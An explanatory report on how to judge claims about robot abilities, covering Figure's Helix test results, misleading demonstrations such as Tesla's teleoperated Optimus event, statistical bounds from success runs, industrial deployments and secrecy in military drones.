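Training data is probably the most valuable secret. Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, trains its Helix 2.5 model on a private collection of videos of people doing everyday things. Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, reports Figure's claim that more than 86,000 people contribute each week and that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day. By comparison, π0.5, a strong model from Physical Intelligence, learned from tens of thousands of hours of robot data in total, according to itcanthink, in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* An hour of a person folding towels probably teaches a robot less than an hour of a robot folding them, but competitors can't measure the difference because they can't inspect Figure's videos.

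Figure's own experiment suggests that this data matters a lot. The company trained two versions of a model with the same design and the same examples of each chore, but only one had first learned from the videos. In homes new to both versions, that one had a success rate of 56%, compared with 9% for the other, as Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports. Someone inspecting the robot's body could not have told which version it was running.

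Companies are more open about their control methods, but usually only in outline. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* explains that S0, one part of the system, learned entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once. Competitors can learn from this which approach worked, but they would still have to build the simulations and collect their own data.

### Five ways a demonstration can overstate

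In October 2024, Tesla held an event near Los Angeles where its Optimus robots served drinks and talked to guests. Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video", according to PC Gamer. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Tesla employees remotely oversaw many of the robots' interactions with guests, and that the robots walked without outside control. TelecomLive's *Tesla's optimus bots remotely operated by humans at recent cybercab event* excerpts the Bloomberg report.

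Tesla didn't advertise the remote control, although Fortune (2025) reports that at least one robot told a guest it was "assisted by a human". The investor Gene Munster later said he had been "fooled", according to The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). The event was very weak evidence that Tesla's AI could tend a bar, but it was good evidence about the hardware, because a person can't pour a drink through a robot whose hands are too clumsy to hold the glass.

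Companies sometimes disclose remote help. The robotics company 1X takes orders for a $20,000 home robot, NEO, and tells buyers they can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar chores, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

A robot that succeeds in one of every five attempts has an 89% chance of producing at least one successful take in ten. Well-documented cases of companies publishing only the successful take are hard to find, because only the company has the others. But some published success rates show how misleading a single clip could be. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes a Physical Intelligence robot that unlocked a door with a key. The company's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time across the set of difficult tasks that included this one.

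Long recordings are harder to cherry-pick. Figure once published an uncut hour of a robot sorting packages, and it released about four hours of footage with Helix 2.5, according to 凤凰网's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

Some robot demonstrations take place in a prepared setting that makes the task easier. A robot at the University of California, Berkeley, helped assemble a simple IKEA shelf, but a person did all the screwing and the last plank had specially made handles. Tesla showed Optimus dropping a rubbish bag into an outdoor bin in a controlled training warehouse. The robot didn't have to do the harder parts of the chore, which are taking the bag out of an indoor bin, closing the bag and carrying it outside.

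Robots in the review typically worked three to ten times slower than people, and companies often speed up the footage. The playback speed changes during SkildAI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case, so Rivière and Denain could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person. Some videos of robots tidying bedrooms run at up to ten times normal speed. Slowness matters less in a home, where the owner can leave the robot to work, than on a production line, where a slow robot holds up the next machine.

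A demonstration can overstate a robot's abilities if the robot trained on the same task or in the same place. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had practised on that lock. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots tidied a bedroom in two minutes, but according to Infobae, Helix 02, Figure's earlier model, relied on data from the same places where it later worked. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls coping with new settings and objects the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity, and a demonstration in a familiar room doesn't test that ability.

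### What ten successes prove

Suppose a robot fails a proportion *p* of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that such a run leaves plausible, at the usual 95% one-sided level, is the one that would produce the run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a robot succeeds in all ten of its trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 26%. The robot may be much more reliable than that, but ten trials can't rule out a failure rate of one in four.

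| Successes without any failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound holds only if the company counts every attempt and tests the robot under the conditions in which people will use it. If the company films until it has ten good takes in a row, the calculation is invalid.

The same reasoning applies to running time. DYNA Robotics ran a napkin-folding robot for 24 hours without human intervention. If interventions happen at random, that run is compatible with a true rate of up to 3/24 an hour, or one every eight hours. That rate might be acceptable in a laundry, but it might not be in a hospital that leaves a robot alone at night.

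Interventions also raise operating costs. If each robot needs six remote interventions an hour, lasting two minutes each, one operator can supervise at most five robots. A company could truthfully report that 99% of tasks were completed successfully and still need an operator for every five robots.

Anyone judging a claim should therefore ask:

- How many attempts did the company make, and did it report all of them?
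- What share succeeded, and did partial success count?
- Had the robot trained with these objects or in these rooms?
- How many times an hour did a person step in, on site or remotely?
- How many hours did the robot work with nobody watching?

### What independent and company tests found

Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in September 2026 answers most of these questions well. The company used 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data, and tested three chores: tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. It fixed the scoring rules in advance, gave no credit for partial success, and counted any safety intervention as a failure. The toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, though it had practised the chores elsewhere.

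According to Леви, 237 of 420 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 52% to 61%. The true uncertainty is larger, because attempts in the same home are likely to succeed or fail together.

A success rate of 56% is too low for a product, but it is better than it sounds because tidying the living room meant putting away 13 to 15 toys. A robot that handles each toy correctly 96% of the time will clear a room of 14 toys only 56% of the time. Still, Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that the results are the company's own and have not been independently peer reviewed.

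Independent comparisons cover simpler robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared seven *policies*, trained programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks, ran two policies in turn on the same type of robot arm, and picked the better one without knowing which was which. They made 612 such comparisons and also scored the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 attempts in all.

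Atreya and colleagues found that a conventional test, with 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy, ranked robot policies less accurately than their own method, which needed only about 100 comparisons to produce a good ranking. The policies were fairly good at picking up and placing objects but often failed with tools, cloth or instructions that had several steps. Even the strongest policy sometimes froze after a mistake, held on to an object it should have released, or moved when the instruction was to do nothing.

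That policy, π0-FAST, later completed 23% of attempts on one set of simulated tasks from NVIDIA, where it ranks 18th of 21 policies. So policies have improved since 2025, but success rates remain modest on other tests. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a third-party summary, lists a best score of 37% in February 2026, with π0.5 at 18%.

These rankings also have weaknesses. According to itcanthink, some teams tried to game RoboArena by volunteering to evaluate policies and then leaving many comparisons unfinished. The site now marks policies that have too few results. The original study also included only publicly available policies, so it can't show how Figure's or Tesla's private systems compare.

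### What worked for customers

Robots at customers' sites are often more reliable than those in household tests, mostly because their jobs are much simpler.

| Robot and task | Where | Amount of work | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, three chores | 30 unfamiliar homes, company test | 420 attempts | 56% | Up to three minutes allowed per towel |
| Figure, sorting packages | Company demonstration | 1 hour, uncut | About 95% | About a quarter of a worker's |
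| DYNA, folding napkins | 24-hour company run | More than 850 napkins | 99.4% | About 60% of a person's |
| DYNA, folding towels | Ten commercial clients | More than 200,000 towels in three months | 99% accepted | Unknown |
| Leju, loading parts | Car-parts factory | About 60,000 parts | Above 98% | 35 to 40 seconds, against 15 for a skilled worker |

The Leju figures come from City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, which describes about a dozen humanoids at the Chinese manufacturer ZhaoFeng. The robots couldn't grip the parts steadily when they arrived and needed about 15,000 rounds of practice. Oil on the floor, changing light and people walking past caused problems that hadn't come up in the laboratory.

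The robots handled about 60,000 parts in 1,000 hours, or one a minute, so even the final failure rate of 2% would mean about one failure an hour. If the 1,000 hours is the total for all the robots, as the number of parts suggests, each worked only about 70 to 80 hours in a year.

BMW says it tested Figure's previous robot for ten months at its South Carolina plant in 2025. The robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Market Business News, but those totals don't show how often a worker had to help. BMW also adapted the plant to the robot by adding safety barriers and improving 5G coverage.

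Customers generally pay for much narrower work than the videos show. DYNA has demonstrated robots folding shirts, but the robots in its large commercial deployment handle towels and napkins. UBTech, a Chinese company, shows its Walker S2 humanoids carrying boxes and changing their own batteries. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the company admits they are 30% to 50% as productive as people, and that a person still has to swap the robots' hands between tasks.

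The most dependable robots in the review are less exciting to watch. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows products in a zone without people, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots doing this kind of warehouse work succeed more than 99% of the time. Someone who judged robotics only by humanoid videos would overestimate household robots and could easily underestimate warehouse robots.

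### Military robots

Military robots need a separate estimate, because their makers don't have to impress the public to find a buyer. The RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone that Lockheed Martin built and the US Air Force flies for the CIA, was in Afghanistan by late 2007. Photographs of an unidentified drone at Kandahar airfield circulated in 2009, months before the Air Force confirmed in December that the RQ-170 existed. That confirmation came about two years after the drone's first known deployment, and longer after its first flight.

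Outsiders could see the drone's shape in the photographs but could learn little about its sensors or software. Iran was able to examine one directly after capturing it in December 2011. Iranian officials said their cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the drone and landed it. The US government first denied Iran's claims, but President Obama later acknowledged that the drone was American and asked for it back. Iran has since produced drones based on it, though a similar shape doesn't mean similar abilities. The United States was still using the RQ-170 in 2026, during its intervention in Venezuela.

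Another stealth drone, usually called the RQ-180, has stayed secret for longer. The trade press described it in 2013, but the Air Force has published almost nothing about it. As with the RQ-170, outsiders learned that the aircraft probably existed long before they could judge how good it was.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 relied on a secret plan more than on secret technology. Ukrainian agents hid small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them near the bases. Ukraine's president said the operation used 117 drones and took about a year and a half to prepare. Small attack drones were already common in the war, so better information about drone technology would not have given Russia much warning.

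Two years is therefore a reasonable minimum for how long a state can fly an advanced drone without admitting it, but one well-dated case can't give an upper limit. That limit is probably higher for software, since a drone with new navigation or targeting software can look exactly like the old model.

### Why a lead in robotics is hard to hide

An AI company can test a new model inside a data centre, but a robot eventually has to work where its customers are. Figure needed 30 homes for its test, and BMW's factory staff could watch Figure's robot for ten months. A military drone needs an airfield, and once it flies over another country it can crash or be captured by an opponent.

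A laboratory can build five prototypes quietly, but large-scale production is harder to hide because suppliers of motors, batteries and sensors can see their orders growing. UBTech, for example, delivered 500 humanoids in 2025 and aims to make 10,000 in 2026. Production on that scale also takes time, so even a company with a much better design can't quickly build a large fleet.

Secrecy also hurts the developer. UBTech's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, says that robots in the field supply the data that improves later ones. A company that keeps its best robot in the laboratory learns little about how it handles oily floors or unfamiliar furniture, so a competitor with a worse robot and more customers might overtake it.

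These limits apply mostly to hardware. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% came from training alone, and a company could install an improvement like that on robots it has already sold. A hidden lead in commercial robotics is therefore more likely to be in software, and more likely to last months than years. Robot makers rarely say when they first achieved a result, so this is a judgement based on how the industry works.

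Repeat orders are one of the better public signs of how good the robots are. A first order can be a precaution, and Tam says some manufacturers buy humanoids for fear of falling behind competitors such as Tesla. A customer that orders more after a year does so knowing the robots' failure rate, which the video left out.
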